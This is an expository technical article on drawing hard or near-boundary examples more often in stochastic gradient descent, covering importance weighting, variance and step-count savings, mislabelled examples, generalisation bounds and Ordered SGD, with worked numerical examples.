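# Sampling hard and near-boundary examples more often in stochastic gradient descent, and what this does to generalisation guarantees

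## Uniform and uneven sampling in stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model through many small corrections. Each correction uses one training example, or a small batch, picked at random, and shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that example or batch. An exact correction would need a pass over the entire data set, but a random example gives a rough estimate for a tiny fraction of the work. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026), this is why SGD became the dominant method for training large models.

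The standard version of stochastic gradient descent draws every example with the same probability, but the method does not require this. A sampler can draw some examples more often, such as those that the current model misclassifies or those close to its decision boundary, and training then sometimes needs fewer steps. This raises the practical question of when uneven sampling reduces the number of steps, and the theoretical question of why a sampling rule that depends on the training data needs a different proof that the trained model will work on new data.

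### One training run

Take n training examples z_1, ..., z_n, each an input x with a label y, and write h for the model's parameters. At step t, SGD draws a number i_t between 1 and n and sets

h_t = h_{t−1} − η_t ∇F(h_{t−1}, z_{i_t}).

Here F is the training objective, ∇F is its gradient (the direction in which F rises fastest) and η_t is the step size. The indices drawn over T steps form the sequence θ = (i_1, ..., i_T). If the starting parameters are fixed, this sequence is the only source of randomness in the run. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (London, 2017) therefore represents a run as A(S, θ), a deterministic procedure A applied to a data set S and a random θ.

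Suppose the data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the model is a single number h, and F is (h − z)²/2. The gradient is h − z, so with a step size of one half, each step moves h halfway towards the number drawn. Starting from 0, the index sequence (1, 2, 3) takes h to 1, then 2.5, then 5.75. The sequence (3, 2, 1) ends at 3.125 and (3, 3, 3) at 7.875. Each sequence always gives the same result. Uniform sampling gives each of the 27 possible sequences a probability of 1/27. Drawing the 9 more often makes the sequences that end high more likely and, unless something corrects for the extra draws, also pulls the typical result away from 5, the average of the data.

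### Margins, and a picture of 1,000 points

A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, one or more per class, and the border between them is the decision boundary. The margin of an example is its distance from this boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side. For a linear classifier with weight vector w and labels +1 and −1, the margin is y(w·x)/‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), which has length 5, the point (2, 1) with label +1 has a margin of 10/5 = 2, and the point (1, −0.5) with the same label has a margin of 0.2. If the first point had label −1 instead, the classifier would get it wrong and its margin would be −2. This distance is hard to compute for deep networks, so people usually use the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class.

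Suppose 980 of 1,000 training points lie far from the boundary on the correct side and 20 lie close to it. In 100 uniform draws with replacement, a near-boundary point comes up twice on average, and the chance that none comes up is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A sampler that gave half its draws to the 20 near-boundary points would, on average, draw them 50 times in 100 draws and include about 18 of the 20 at least once. Uniform sampling needs 2,500 draws to average 50 from the same group.

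Whether the other 98 draws are wasted depends on the loss. Under the logistic loss, a standard choice for classification, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to its score has size 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the score, signed so that it is positive when the classification is correct. This size is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.0067 at m = 5, about 75 times smaller, so a well-classified point hardly moves the model. Such points become more common as training succeeds. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, point out that once a classifier errs on 0.13% of its training set, only one example in 769 is still informative. Early in training, nearly every point is informative, so uneven sampling has little benefit. The ratio of 50 hits to 2 is therefore a poor guide to the number of steps saved.

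### Three reasons an example can be hard

In sampling methods, an example counts as hard if the current model has high loss on it, gets it wrong or predicts it with low confidence. An example can be hard in this sense for several reasons.

An example may be hard because it lies near the boundary, like a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. It may also be hard because it is rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler describe a watermelon shown to a face detector, which has a face's oval outline and something like eyes, but no nose or mouth. Watermelons are rare in most training sets. Or the example may be hard because it is mislabelled. It can then lie deep inside the region of its true class, with a large negative margin for the wrong label.

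Papers categorise hard examples differently. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2023) counts examples as hard if they are under-represented, unlike the rest of their class, or near the boundary, and treats wrong labels as a separate problem. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mislabelled, rare and complex examples, while *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) distinguishes mislabelled, outlying and atypical ones. All three separate mislabelled examples from the rest, and this matters more here than the exact categories. Sampling a near-boundary or rare example more often can teach the model something true, whereas sampling a mislabelled one more often teaches it an error faster.

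The scores that take the least computation do not distinguish mislabelled examples from hard ones. Forouzesh and Thiran note that both have high loss and low confidence and are learned late. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two images of a nevus, a benign mole, one wrongly labelled as melanoma and the other correctly labelled but difficult, and finds that the model's uncertainty alone cannot reliably tell such cases apart. Looking at the data directly does not resolve the problem either. In regions of the input space with only a few examples and conflicting labels, the main difficulty is separating rare but useful examples from mistakes, according to *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024).

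How much this matters depends on the share of wrong labels, which can be large. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, studied several image collections labelled by people. The share of wrong labels was 5.1% in CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs for which they used one randomly chosen annotator's label per image, and 40.2% in the noisiest sets. At the lower rate, the 1,000 points in the example above would include 51 wrong labels, more than twice the number of near-boundary points. If the two groups do not overlap, a sampler that spreads its extra draws evenly over all points that look hard will use 72% of them on mislabelled points.

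In real data the groups do overlap, because people mislabel confusing examples. In CIFAR-100N, a 100-class dataset, Li and colleagues found that 35% of the wrong labels name a class from the same broad family as the true one. Before a network has fitted its wrong labels, their high loss makes them easy to identify, but it would also make a loss-based sampler pick them more often. By the end of training the network has memorised them, and the loss separates wrong from right labels much less well.

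Maini and colleagues separate mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones more accurately by training a network on one half of the data, continuing to train it on the other half, and recording when it starts to misclassify examples from the first half. It tends to misclassify the mislabelled examples first. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels deliberately corrupted, this method ranked a mislabelled example above a correct one 94% of the time, against 58% to 90% for scores taken from ordinary training. But it needs a second round of training, so its scores arrive too late for a sampler that has to choose its next example during the first.

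### Risk, and why the proof has to change

Saving steps is useful only if the resulting model works on new data. The loss L(h, z) measures how badly a model with parameters h does on example z. It can differ from the objective F. For example, people often judge a classifier by its error rate but train it on a smooth substitute, because the error rate has no useful gradient. The risk is the expected loss on a new example from the same source as the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly, so one computes the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n training examples. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. A classifier that errs on 30 of 1,000 training examples and on 5% of new ones has an empirical risk of 3%, a risk of 5% and a gap of 2 percentage points.

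The empirical risk weights every example equally, however often the sampler draws it. If five training examples have losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the empirical risk is 0.3. If a sampler draws the last example half the time and the other four equally often, the average loss over its draws is 0.525. Estimating the training loss from the sampled batches would therefore make the model look worse than it is.

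One standard way to bound the generalisation gap is to prove algorithmic stability, meaning that replacing a single training example barely changes the trained model's loss. Suppose we train once on 1,000 examples and again with one of them replaced, using the same sequence of indices in both runs. With uniform sampling, the two runs use different examples in only about one of 1,000 steps. If each step is small and the loss is well behaved, the runs end with similar parameters.

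With an adaptive sampler, replacing one example can change the index sequence. Suppose the replaced example was one of the 20 near-boundary points that share half the draws, so it accounted for about 25 steps in 1,000. If an easy point takes its place, those draws go to other examples. The model then follows a different path, other examples become hard, and the sampling probabilities shift again. The data now affect the result through both the gradients and the choice of which gradients to use. Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2025), in *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling*, say that stability alone cannot handle arbitrary data-dependent sampling. They build on London's paper, which combines stability with a PAC-Bayes bound. This approach fixes a prior P over index sequences, usually the uniform one, before seeing the data. The posterior Q, the distribution that generates the sequence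 used in the run, can depend on the data in any way. The guarantee weakens as Q moves away from P.

The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(θ) ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)),

where the sum runs over all index sequences. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. For a single draw from four examples, let P be uniform and let Q be (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8). The divergence is 0.17 nats. For the sampler that gives half its draws to 20 points in 1,000, it is 1.27 nats per draw, on a scale where the maximum, reached by drawing one example every time, is ln 1,000, or 6.9. Over independent draws the divergences add up, so 100 steps cost 127 nats. Long runs with a strong preference get expensive.

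### From boosting to adaptive samplers

Concentrating on hard examples is older than deep learning. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduced AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, into one accurate weighted vote. Each round trains a weak classifier on weighted examples and measures its weighted error ε. The algorithm then multiplies the weights of misclassified examples by √((1−ε)/ε), divides the others by the same factor and rescales all the weights to sum to one. With ten equally weighted examples and two mistakes, ε is 0.2 and the factor is 2. The two misclassified examples then have weights of 0.25 each and the eight correct ones 0.0625 each, so the mistakes carry half the total weight in the next round. Freund and Schapire (1999) explain in *A Short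 Introduction to Boosting* that a weak learner that cannot use weights can instead be trained on examples drawn in proportion to them. They also noticed that the examples with the highest weights were often mislabelled or ambiguous, and that a large number of these could harm the result.

AdaBoost keeps its weights fixed for a whole round. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's focused online learning (2016) applied the same idea to SGD, but changed the sampling probabilities after every step. London (2017) gave generalisation bounds for samplers of this kind. His motivating example was a data set in which most examples are easy, for instance those far from the decision boundary, and a few are difficult, "near the decision boundary, or noisy". Noisy examples include mislabelled ones, for which the argument that uniform sampling slows progress on difficult examples is much less appealing.

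*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) studies a linear classifier trained with squared loss on P examples with N input dimensions, and defines hardness as closeness to a reference boundary. When P is much larger than N, it is best to keep only the 2N hardest examples. The error then falls in proportion to 1/P instead of 1/√P, so a hundred times more data cuts it a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The simulations of this result rank examples using the true boundary and contain no wrong labels, and neither condition is guaranteed in practice. When data are scarce, keeping the easier examples can be better.

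The evidence from language-model training is messier. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the differences in reward between its attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem it always solves. They trained on the 10% of problems that the starting model failed most often. On grade-school mathematics, this raised the accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter model by 34.2 percentage points, against 3.5 for the easiest 10%. A random 10%, which is the more relevant comparison because the alternative to a hard-example sampler is a uniform one, gave 29.5 points. For two larger models, the advantage over random selection was 4.6 and 1.1 points. It was larger on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, between 4 and 15 points, though that test had only about 125 problems.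 In both papers the examples are selected once, before training starts, whereas an adaptive sampler has to keep re-estimating which examples are hard as the model changes.

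## Estimating how many training steps uneven sampling can save

The saving is easiest to calculate when uneven sampling leaves the training goal unchanged, so that the model still minimises the average of F over all n examples, each counted equally. This requires multiplying each example's gradient by its importance weight, 1/(n p_i), where p_i is the probability of drawing example i. An example drawn at twice the uniform rate has a weight of one half, so it moves the model twice as often but half as far each time.

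### Importance weights keep the average gradient

Write g_i for the gradient of F on example i at the current parameters. The step becomes

h_t = h_{t−1} − η_t g_i/(n p_i),

and the expected value of the weighted gradient is

Σ p_i · g_i/(n p_i) = (1/n) Σ g_i.

The probabilities cancel, so the weighted gradient is an unbiased estimate of the average gradient as long as every example with a non-zero gradient has some chance of being drawn. The probabilities only need to be fixed before each draw, so they can change at every step in response to the current model, as they do in the algorithm in Zhao and Zhang's *Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2014).

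For the numbers 2, 4 and 9 again, with the model at h = 0, the gradients are −2, −4 and −9, which average −5. A sampler that draws the 9 half the time and the 2 and 4 a quarter of the time each gives the 9 a weight of 2/3 and the others a weight of 4/3. The weighted gradients are −8/3 for the 2, −16/3 for the 4 and −6 for the 9, and their average over the sampler's draws is again −5.

### The best probabilities for a single step

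Since all these samplers give the right gradient on average, they differ only in how widely single draws scatter around it. The second moment of the weighted gradient is

S(p) = Σ p_i ‖g_i/(n p_i)‖² = (1/n²) Σ ‖g_i‖²/p_i.

The variance is S(p) minus the squared length of the average gradient. That second quantity is the same for every sampler, so whichever sampler minimises S(p) also minimises the variance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the minimum:

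(Σ ‖g_i‖)² = (Σ √p_i · ‖g_i‖/√p_i)² ≤ (Σ p_i)(Σ ‖g_i‖²/p_i) = n² S(p).

S(p) is therefore never smaller than the square of the mean gradient norm, and reaches this minimum when p_i is proportional to ‖g_i‖. Under uniform sampling, S is the mean of the squared norms. The difference between this value and the minimum is the variance of the norms across examples, so the possible saving depends entirely on how unequal the norms are.

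Suppose 990 of 1,000 gradients have norm 0.1 and ten have norm 10. The mean squared norm is 1.01, the mean norm is 0.199 and its square is 0.0396, so the best sampler reduces the second moment about 25-fold. It gives the ten large gradients about half of all draws. After weighting, every gradient has length 0.199, so a single draw can no longer move the model far in the wrong direction. If all 1,000 norms were equal, uniform sampling would be best and there would be no saving.

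The earlier example of 20 near-boundary points among 1,000 falls between these cases. Suppose the loss is logistic, all inputs have the same length, the 20 points have a score of 0 and the other 980 have a score of 5. The best sampler then gives the 20 points 60% of its draws and reduces S by a factor of about 18. The earlier sampler, which gave them half its draws, does nearly as well, reducing S by a factor of 17.6.

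Even the best sampler can leave some noise. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (Kutsuna, 2025) gives the lowest achievable variance as the square of the mean gradient norm minus the squared norm of the mean gradient. With the numbers 2, 4 and 9 and the model at h = 0, this minimum is zero because all the gradients point the same way, and sampling in proportion to their norms makes every weighted gradient −5. At the solution, h = 5, the gradients are 3, 1 and −4, which cancel on average, and the best sampler reduces the variance only from 8.67 to 7.11. Near a solution like this, most of the noise comes from gradients pointing in different directions, and no choice of sampling probabilities removes it.

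### From lower variance to fewer steps

Lower variance saves steps mainly because it permits larger ones. Salaün, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization*, cite a bound for SGD with a constant step size η on a smooth, strongly convex objective, meaning a bowl-shaped one whose curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction:

E‖h_t − h*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)^t ‖h_0 − h*‖² + 2ησ²/μ.

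Here h* is the minimiser and σ² is the variance of the gradient estimate at h*. The first term is the remaining distance from the starting point, which shrinks faster when η is larger. The second is a noise level that further steps do not reduce. If σ² falls 25-fold, η can rise 25-fold at the same noise level, and the first term shrinks about 25 times faster, provided the larger steps do not overshoot. Keeping the old step size after changing the sampler can lose most of the benefit. When Kutsuna trained a small network on pictures of clothing, the training loss fell more slowly if the step size was not increased to match the lower variance.

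For convex objectives in general, *Cost-Aware Learning* (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard guarantee as T = D²S(p)/ε², where T is the number of steps, D is the diameter of the parameter region and ε is the tolerated excess in the average objective. A 25-fold reduction in S(p) therefore reduces T 25-fold.

A guarantee for the whole run has to cover every model that training might pass through, so it uses a bound G_i in place of the current norm ‖g_i‖. G_i is the largest gradient norm that example i can produce anywhere in the parameter region. Zhao and Zhang analyse a sampler with fixed probabilities proportional to G_i. Its excess error after T steps is proportional to the mean of the G_i divided by √T. Under uniform sampling, the root mean square of the G_i replaces the mean. The ratio of step counts, uniform to weighted, is again the mean square over the squared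 mean. In parallel work, Needell, Srebro and Ward (2013) reached the same weights for non-smooth objectives in *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz Algorithm*.

Estimates based on these fixed bounds can miss nearly all of the possible saving. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, G_i is essentially the length of the input, because any example can have a badly wrong score under some model. If all inputs are scaled to length 1, as is common, the G_i are equal and the guaranteed saving from a fixed sampler is zero. The current gradient norms may still differ 75-fold late in training, but only a sampler that updates its probabilities as the model changes can use that difference.

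### Estimating the saving during a run

Kutsuna shows that one training batch drawn by the current sampler is enough to estimate the variances of that sampler, of uniform sampling and of the best possible sampler. If r is the importance weight of a drawn example and g is its gradient, the three second moments are, in the same order, the batch average of ‖rg‖², the batch average of r‖g‖², and the square of the batch average of r‖g‖. Subtracting the squared length of the average weighted gradient from each gives the variances.

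Kutsuna defines the effective minibatch size as the batch size multiplied by the ratio of the gradient estimate's variance under uniform sampling to its variance under the current sampling. If uneven sampling cuts the variance to a third, a batch of 128 is as informative as a uniform batch of 384. To check this, Kutsuna recorded the effective size throughout a run with uneven sampling, then trained with uniform batches of the recorded sizes. Training loss and test error followed nearly the same curves in both runs.

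Before building a sampler, one can apply the formulas to uniform batches, where every r is 1, to see whether uneven sampling could save steps. One batch is not enough, because it may contain none of the large gradients. In the example with ten large gradients among 1,000, a uniform batch of 128 misses all ten 28% of the time, and the estimate then shows no possible saving. Averaging the second moments over many batches before taking the ratio avoids this.

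Real samplers only approximate the best probabilities, and Mohri and colleagues give the exact penalty in their guarantee. If p* is the best distribution, p is the one in use, and all examples take the same computation, the number of steps grows by a factor of Σ p*_i²/p_i. This factor is 1.04 for the sampler that gave 50% of its draws to the near-boundary points instead of 60%. Drawing important examples far too rarely adds many more steps than the few wasted by drawing unimportant ones too often, because it produces occasional gradients with enormous weights. For example, a sampler that misjudges the ten large gradients and draws them at a tenth of the uniform rate needs about 250 times as many steps as the best sampler and ten times as many as the uniform one.

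### Curvature and the largest smoothness constant

The step size has another limit besides noise, and this is where the best-known result on weighted sampling comes in. Let L_i be the smoothness constant of example i, which is the fastest rate at which its gradient can change as the parameters move. (The subscript distinguishes it from the loss L(h, z).) A large L_i means a sharply curved objective, on which a long step overshoots. Needell and colleagues prove that for smooth convex objectives with a strongly convex average, uniform SGD brings the expected squared distance to the solution from ε_0 down to ε within

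k = 2 ln(2ε_0/ε) · (L_max/μ + σ²/(μ²ε))

steps. L_max is the largest smoothness constant, and σ², the residual, is the mean squared gradient norm of the individual examples at the solution under uniform sampling. The residual is zero if one model minimises F on every example at once. A single sharply curved example can thus slow down the entire run, because the proof requires a step size below 1/L_max.

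When examples are sampled with probability proportional to L_i, the importance weights scale down the losses with above-average L_i and scale up the others, so every reweighted loss has smoothness constant L_avg, the average of the L_i. The first term in the brackets then becomes L_avg/μ.

An example in the paper shows how large the difference can be. It has N + 1 objectives in two parameters. The first is (N/2)(h_1 − b)², where b is either 1 or −1, and the other N are all h_2²/2. Only the first objective contains information about b. A uniform sampler picks it with probability 1/(N + 1) per draw, so it needs N + 1 draws on average (1,000 when N = 999) before it can do better than guess. The smoothness constants are N for the first objective and 1 for each of the others, which sum to 2N, so the weighted sampler picks the first objective half the time and needs two draws on average.

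The same example shows the problem with step size. For N = 999, a step size of 1 solves any flat objective in one step but multiplies the distance to b by 998 on the sharply curved one. A step size of 1/999 solves the curved objective in one step but moves h_2 only about a thousandth of the way to its target per draw. With importance weights, a step size of about one half solves either kind exactly in one draw.

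Recent work extends this comparison to other settings. *Descending Everest, Part II* (2026) covers convex objectives whose curvature can grow with the size of the gradient, and finds that the ratio of the largest constant to the average can still be of order n. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) proves that a method with importance sampling converges on min-max problems, which minimise an objective over one set of variables and maximise it over another. *Convergence Analysis of SGD under Expected Smoothness* (2025) bounds the second moment of the gradient using the largest value of L_i/(n p_i), divided by the batch size. This bound needs smoothness but not convexity, and sampling with probabilities proportional to L_i again replaces the largest L_i with the average. All of these results are upper bounds on step counts or noise. As *Descending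 Everest, Part II* points out, a better bound for weighted sampling does not mean that every method with uniform sampling is slower.

### The larger residual, and mixing in uniform draws

In the N + 1 quadratics, one model fits every example. When no such model exists, weighting the sampling by L_i can increase the residual term in Needell and colleagues' guarantee by a factor of up to L_avg/L_min. This is because examples with small L_i are drawn rarely and carry large importance weights, so if their gradients are non-zero at the solution, each draw pushes the model away from it.

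Suppose half the examples have a smoothness constant of 100 and the other half a constant of 1, and only the second half have non-zero gradients at the solution. Weighted sampling reduces the curvature term from 100 to 50.5 but multiplies the residual by 50.5.

The remedy is to make half the draws uniform and half weighted, which the paper calls partially biased sampling. No example then falls below half its uniform probability, so no importance weight exceeds 2. The guarantee becomes

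k = 4 ln(2ε_0/ε) · (L_avg/μ + σ²/(μ²ε)).

In the example, the mixture has a curvature term of 67 and nearly doubles the residual. More generally, if a share λ of the draws is uniform, the importance weights are at most 1/λ and the curvature term is at most L_avg/(1 − λ). Making a tenth of the draws uniform therefore limits the weights to 10, but the residual can still grow tenfold.

Whether the mixture is worth using depends on the accuracy required, because the residual term grows as 1/ε while the curvature term stays the same. With L_max/μ = 1,000, L_avg/μ = 2 and σ²/μ² = 0.01, the bound on the number of steps needed to reach a squared distance of 0.01 from the solution is about 170 times smaller for the mixture than for uniform sampling. For a squared distance of 0.000001, it is 1.8 times larger. The large savings therefore come while the model is still far from the solution, or in problems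 where one model fits nearly every example.

If the residual dominates, the best probabilities are proportional to the gradient norms at the solution, which are unknown until training ends. Another option is to store past gradients and use them to correct each new one, so that the noise disappears as the model approaches the solution. *Descending Everest, Part II* uses such a correction, and its proof of fast convergence requires it.

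### Curvature is not difficulty

This does not yet justify drawing hard examples more often, because a smoothness constant measures how fast the gradient of an example's objective can change, regardless of whether the model classifies the example correctly. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, L_i is a quarter of the squared length of the input. It does not depend on the label, so a mislabelled example has the same L_i as a correctly labelled copy, and it stays fixed as the model learns.

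In the margin example, the point (2, 1) is far from the boundary, with a score of 10 and a squared length of 5, while (1, −0.5) is close to it, with a score of 1 and a squared length of 1.25. A sampler based on smoothness draws points in proportion to squared length, so it draws the far point four times as often as the near one. A sampler based on gradient norms draws the near point about 3,000 times as often as the far one.

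Fixed gradient bounds and smoothness constants also give different sampling probabilities. In linear models, the gradient bound G_i grows with the length of the input and the smoothness constant L_i with its square. Needell and colleagues calculate that probabilities proportional to L_i give the same gradient term as uniform sampling. They suggest averaging the weights based on G_i with those based on L_i, which keeps both terms within a factor of two of their best values.

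The current gradient norm is the only one of these quantities that reflects how difficult an example is, whatever the source of the difficulty. Under the logistic loss, a mislabelled point with a score of −5 has a gradient about twice as large as a point of the same length on the boundary, so the variance-minimising sampler draws it twice as often. As long as the importance weights stay in place, the wrong label has the same average effect on the model's updates as under uniform sampling. The sampler therefore does no additional harm on average, but it offers no protection against wrong labels.

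### What the true norms would cost

Computing the best distribution requires the gradient norm of every example at the current parameters. For n = 1,000, choosing one example takes 1,000 gradient computations. Even with 25 times fewer steps, training would take about 40 times as much computation as with uniform sampling. Zhao and Zhang call this "clearly inefficient". Salaün and colleagues note that for neural networks it would require full backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients, for every data point.

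One workaround, which Zhao and Zhang mention, is to compute all the norms occasionally and reuse them. In the same example, refreshing them every 1,000 steps doubles the computation per step and so reduces the saving from 25-fold to 13-fold, if the norms stay accurate between refreshes. Refreshing every 40 steps uses up the entire saving. Larger data sets make this worse because the computation per refresh grows with n. Practical samplers therefore replace the norm with something faster to compute, such as the loss or the gradient at the network's output.

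The number of steps is also a poor measure of total computation when some examples take more computation than others. Mohri and colleagues show that total computation is then proportional to S(p) times the average computation per draw, and that the best probabilities are proportional to G_i/√c_i, where c_i is the computation example i takes. An example that takes four times as much computation as another with the same gradient bound should be drawn half as often. In a least-squares simulation with 3,000 points and random values of c_i, sampling by gradient bound alone needed the fewest steps, but the rule that includes c_i needed the least total computation. They also prove that when all examples have the same gradient bound and take the same computation, there are convex problems on which no algorithm can beat the usual order of G²/ε² gradient computations, however it samples.

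### Convergence results for samplers that adapt

Learning the sampling probabilities during training is circular, because the best probabilities depend on the solution and finding the solution quickly depends on having good probabilities. *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (Aolaritei, Van Parys and colleagues, 2025) resolves this circularity for convex problems with linear constraints. Its algorithm updates the model and the sampler's parameters together at every step, with no inner loop to optimise either one first. It converges to the solution from any starting point, and in the limit the averaged model parameters have the same variance as if the best sampler at the solution had been used from the start.

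This is the strongest guarantee so far that adaptation can work without prior knowledge, but it is asymptotic, so it does not specify how many steps the sampler needs to become good. "Best" also means best within a family of distributions that the user must choose, and Aolaritei and colleagues do not say how much a particular family speeds up training in practice.

Before the limit, an adaptive sampler can fail completely. *Importance Sampling in Expensive Finite-Sum Optimization via Contextual Bandit Methods* (Menickelly, 2026) gives an example with four quadratic objectives and a method that builds a local model of each objective instead of taking gradient steps. The sampler estimates the smoothness constants as it goes, starting from zero. The method happened to detect the second objective's curvature first. From then on the sampler drew only that objective, so the other three estimates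 stayed at zero and the method never recovered. Uniform sampling solved the same problem. Any sampler that measures only the examples it draws can get stuck this way, although Menickelly calls the example something of a strawman. Making a fixed share of the draws uniform prevents this failure.

Guarantees for convex problems also carry over poorly to neural networks. Salaün and colleagues measured the gradient variance of SRGD, a sampler that stores past gradient norms and has good guarantees for strongly convex problems. It had the lowest variance of five methods when fitting a polynomial, but did worse than the other four, including uniform sampling, when classifying handwritten digits with a three-layer network.

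## Deciding whether to correct for the uneven sampling

The savings in the last section apply when every gradient is multiplied by its importance weight. A sampler can also leave the weights out, so that an example drawn ten times as often counts ten times as much. SGD then usually minimises something other than the average of F over the training examples.

### The objective behind an uncorrected sampler

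Write F_i for the value of F on example i at the current parameters, and call it the example's loss. Suppose the sampler draws example i with probability g(F_i)/Z, where g is a positive, increasing function and Z is the sum of g(F_j) over all n examples. Without importance weights, the expected gradient is

Σ p_i ∇F_i = (1/Z) Σ g(F_i) ∇F_i = (1/Z) ∇ Σ G(F_i),

where G is the antiderivative of g. The last step is the chain rule. On average, SGD therefore moves downhill on the sum of G(F_i), and the factor 1/Z only changes the length of the step.

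If the probabilities are proportional to the loss, then g(u) = u and G(u) = u²/2, so SGD descends the sum of squared losses. If they are proportional to exp(F_i/c) for some constant c, the expected gradient is exactly the gradient of

c ln Σ exp(F_i/c).

This is a soft maximum, which exceeds the largest loss by between 0 and c ln n. For 1,000 examples and c = 0.1, the excess is at most about 0.69. As c approaches zero, the soft maximum tends to the largest loss.

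The derivation requires each example's sampling probability to depend on that example's current loss, so it holds only approximately when the stored losses are out of date. If the probabilities are proportional to gradient norms instead, the expected step is along Σ ‖∇F_i‖ ∇F_i, which is generally not the gradient of any function when the model has more than one parameter. Dropping the weights is therefore a poor choice with gradient-norm sampling, the scheme that minimises variance.

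### Three numbers and four answers

In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 4 and 9 and F = (h − z)²/2, every sampler leads to the mean, 5, when importance weights are used. At h = 5 the losses are 4.5, 0.5 and 8, so a loss-proportional sampler draws the 9 with probability 0.62. Without weights, the expected gradient at h = 5 is −1.38 instead of 0, so h rises to 5.46.

The correction can also be partial. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2017) uses the weight 1/(n p_i^k), where k = 1 gives full correction and k = 0 gives none. If examples are sampled in proportion to their loss, training with this weight minimises the sum of the individual losses, each raised to the power 2 − k.

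| Probabilities proportional to | Correction | What SGD minimises | Result for 2, 4, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the loss | full (k = 1) | average loss | 5 |
| the loss | half (k = 0.5) | sum of losses to the power 1.5 | 5.37 |
| the loss | none (k = 0) | sum of squared losses | 5.46 |
| exp(loss/c), c near 0 | none | largest loss | 5.5 |

The differences are small here because the data contain no extreme value. With 999 zeros and a single 100, the mean is 0.1, loss-proportional sampling without correction gives 9.1, and minimising the largest loss gives 50. If the 100 is a typing error, the last two answers are far worse than the first. If one model brings every loss to zero, it minimises all four objectives, and correction affects only the path training takes.

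Katharopoulos and Fleuret found that half correction sometimes helped on new data. On CIFAR-10, the final test error was 7.97% with uniform sampling, 7.77% with full correction and 7.44% with half correction, averaged over three runs. The advantage disappeared when a small auxiliary network predicted the losses (7.61% against 7.64%). On a word-prediction task with exact losses, half correction did slightly worse than full correction. Values of k below 0, which amplify the large gradients further, made training noisy.

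### Getting the same objective from uniform sampling

Conversely, if uneven sampling without weights amounts to a different loss, one can use that loss directly and sample uniformly. In *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) worked this out for reinforcement learning, where an agent stores its past experiences and repeatedly trains a value network on them. The popular method, prioritised experience replay, draws an experience more often if the network's prediction error e on it is large.

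Sampling uniformly with loss A gives the same expected gradient as sampling unevenly with loss B if, for every example, the gradient of A equals the gradient of B multiplied by the example's priority and divided by the mean priority. For instance, the absolute error |e|, sampled in proportion to |e|, gives the same expected gradient direction as the squared error sampled uniformly. Among all pairs of loss and sampler with the same expected gradient, a pair that uses the absolute error has the lowest variance in the gradient with respect to the network's output, because all its gradients have the same size.

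Prioritised replay usually starts with only a partial correction. Suppose its priorities are |e|^a, where e is the temporal-difference error, and its correction has strength b between 0 and 1. Training with squared error then minimises |e|^(2 + a − ab), so the power is 2.5 when a = 1 and b = 0.5. Minimising the squared error gives the mean of noisy targets, which is what the agent needs, while a higher power pulls the prediction towards outliers.

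Fujimoto and colleagues built a sampler without this bias, together with a uniform-sampling method that has the same expected gradient. On five simulated robot-control tasks the two performed about equally well. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, the sampler scored 7,856 and the uniform method 8,266, compared with 6,438 for the unmodified algorithm and 5,629 with ordinary prioritised replay. The gain there came from the new objective, and uneven sampling added nothing. On ten Atari games the sampler beat prioritised replay by 53% on average, while the uniform method beat it by only 4.5% and did worse in six of the games, so the sampling itself helped there. Any uncorrected sampler whose probabilities depend on the loss can be tested in the same way, by comparing it with uniform sampling on G(F).

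### Training on the hardest part of each batch

*Ordered SGD* (Kawaguchi and Lu, 2019) omits, by design, the weights that would correct for the uneven sampling. It draws a batch of s examples uniformly, computes all s losses, and updates the model using only the q examples with the largest losses. This takes a one-line change to ordinary training code and needs no stored probabilities.

To write down the objective, sort the n training losses from largest to smallest and let F_(j) be the jth. The update includes this example if the batch contains it and at most q − 1 harder ones, which happens with probability

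γ_j = Σ_{l=0}^{q−1} C(j−1, l) C(n−j, s−l−1) / C(n, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ordered SGD then descends

L_q(h) = (1/q) Σ γ_j F_(j),

plus any regularisation term. For the five losses 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with s = 2 and q = 1, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. L_q is 0.47, while the plain average is 0.3. No example can count more than s/q times as much as under uniform sampling, which limits the influence of a single bad label.

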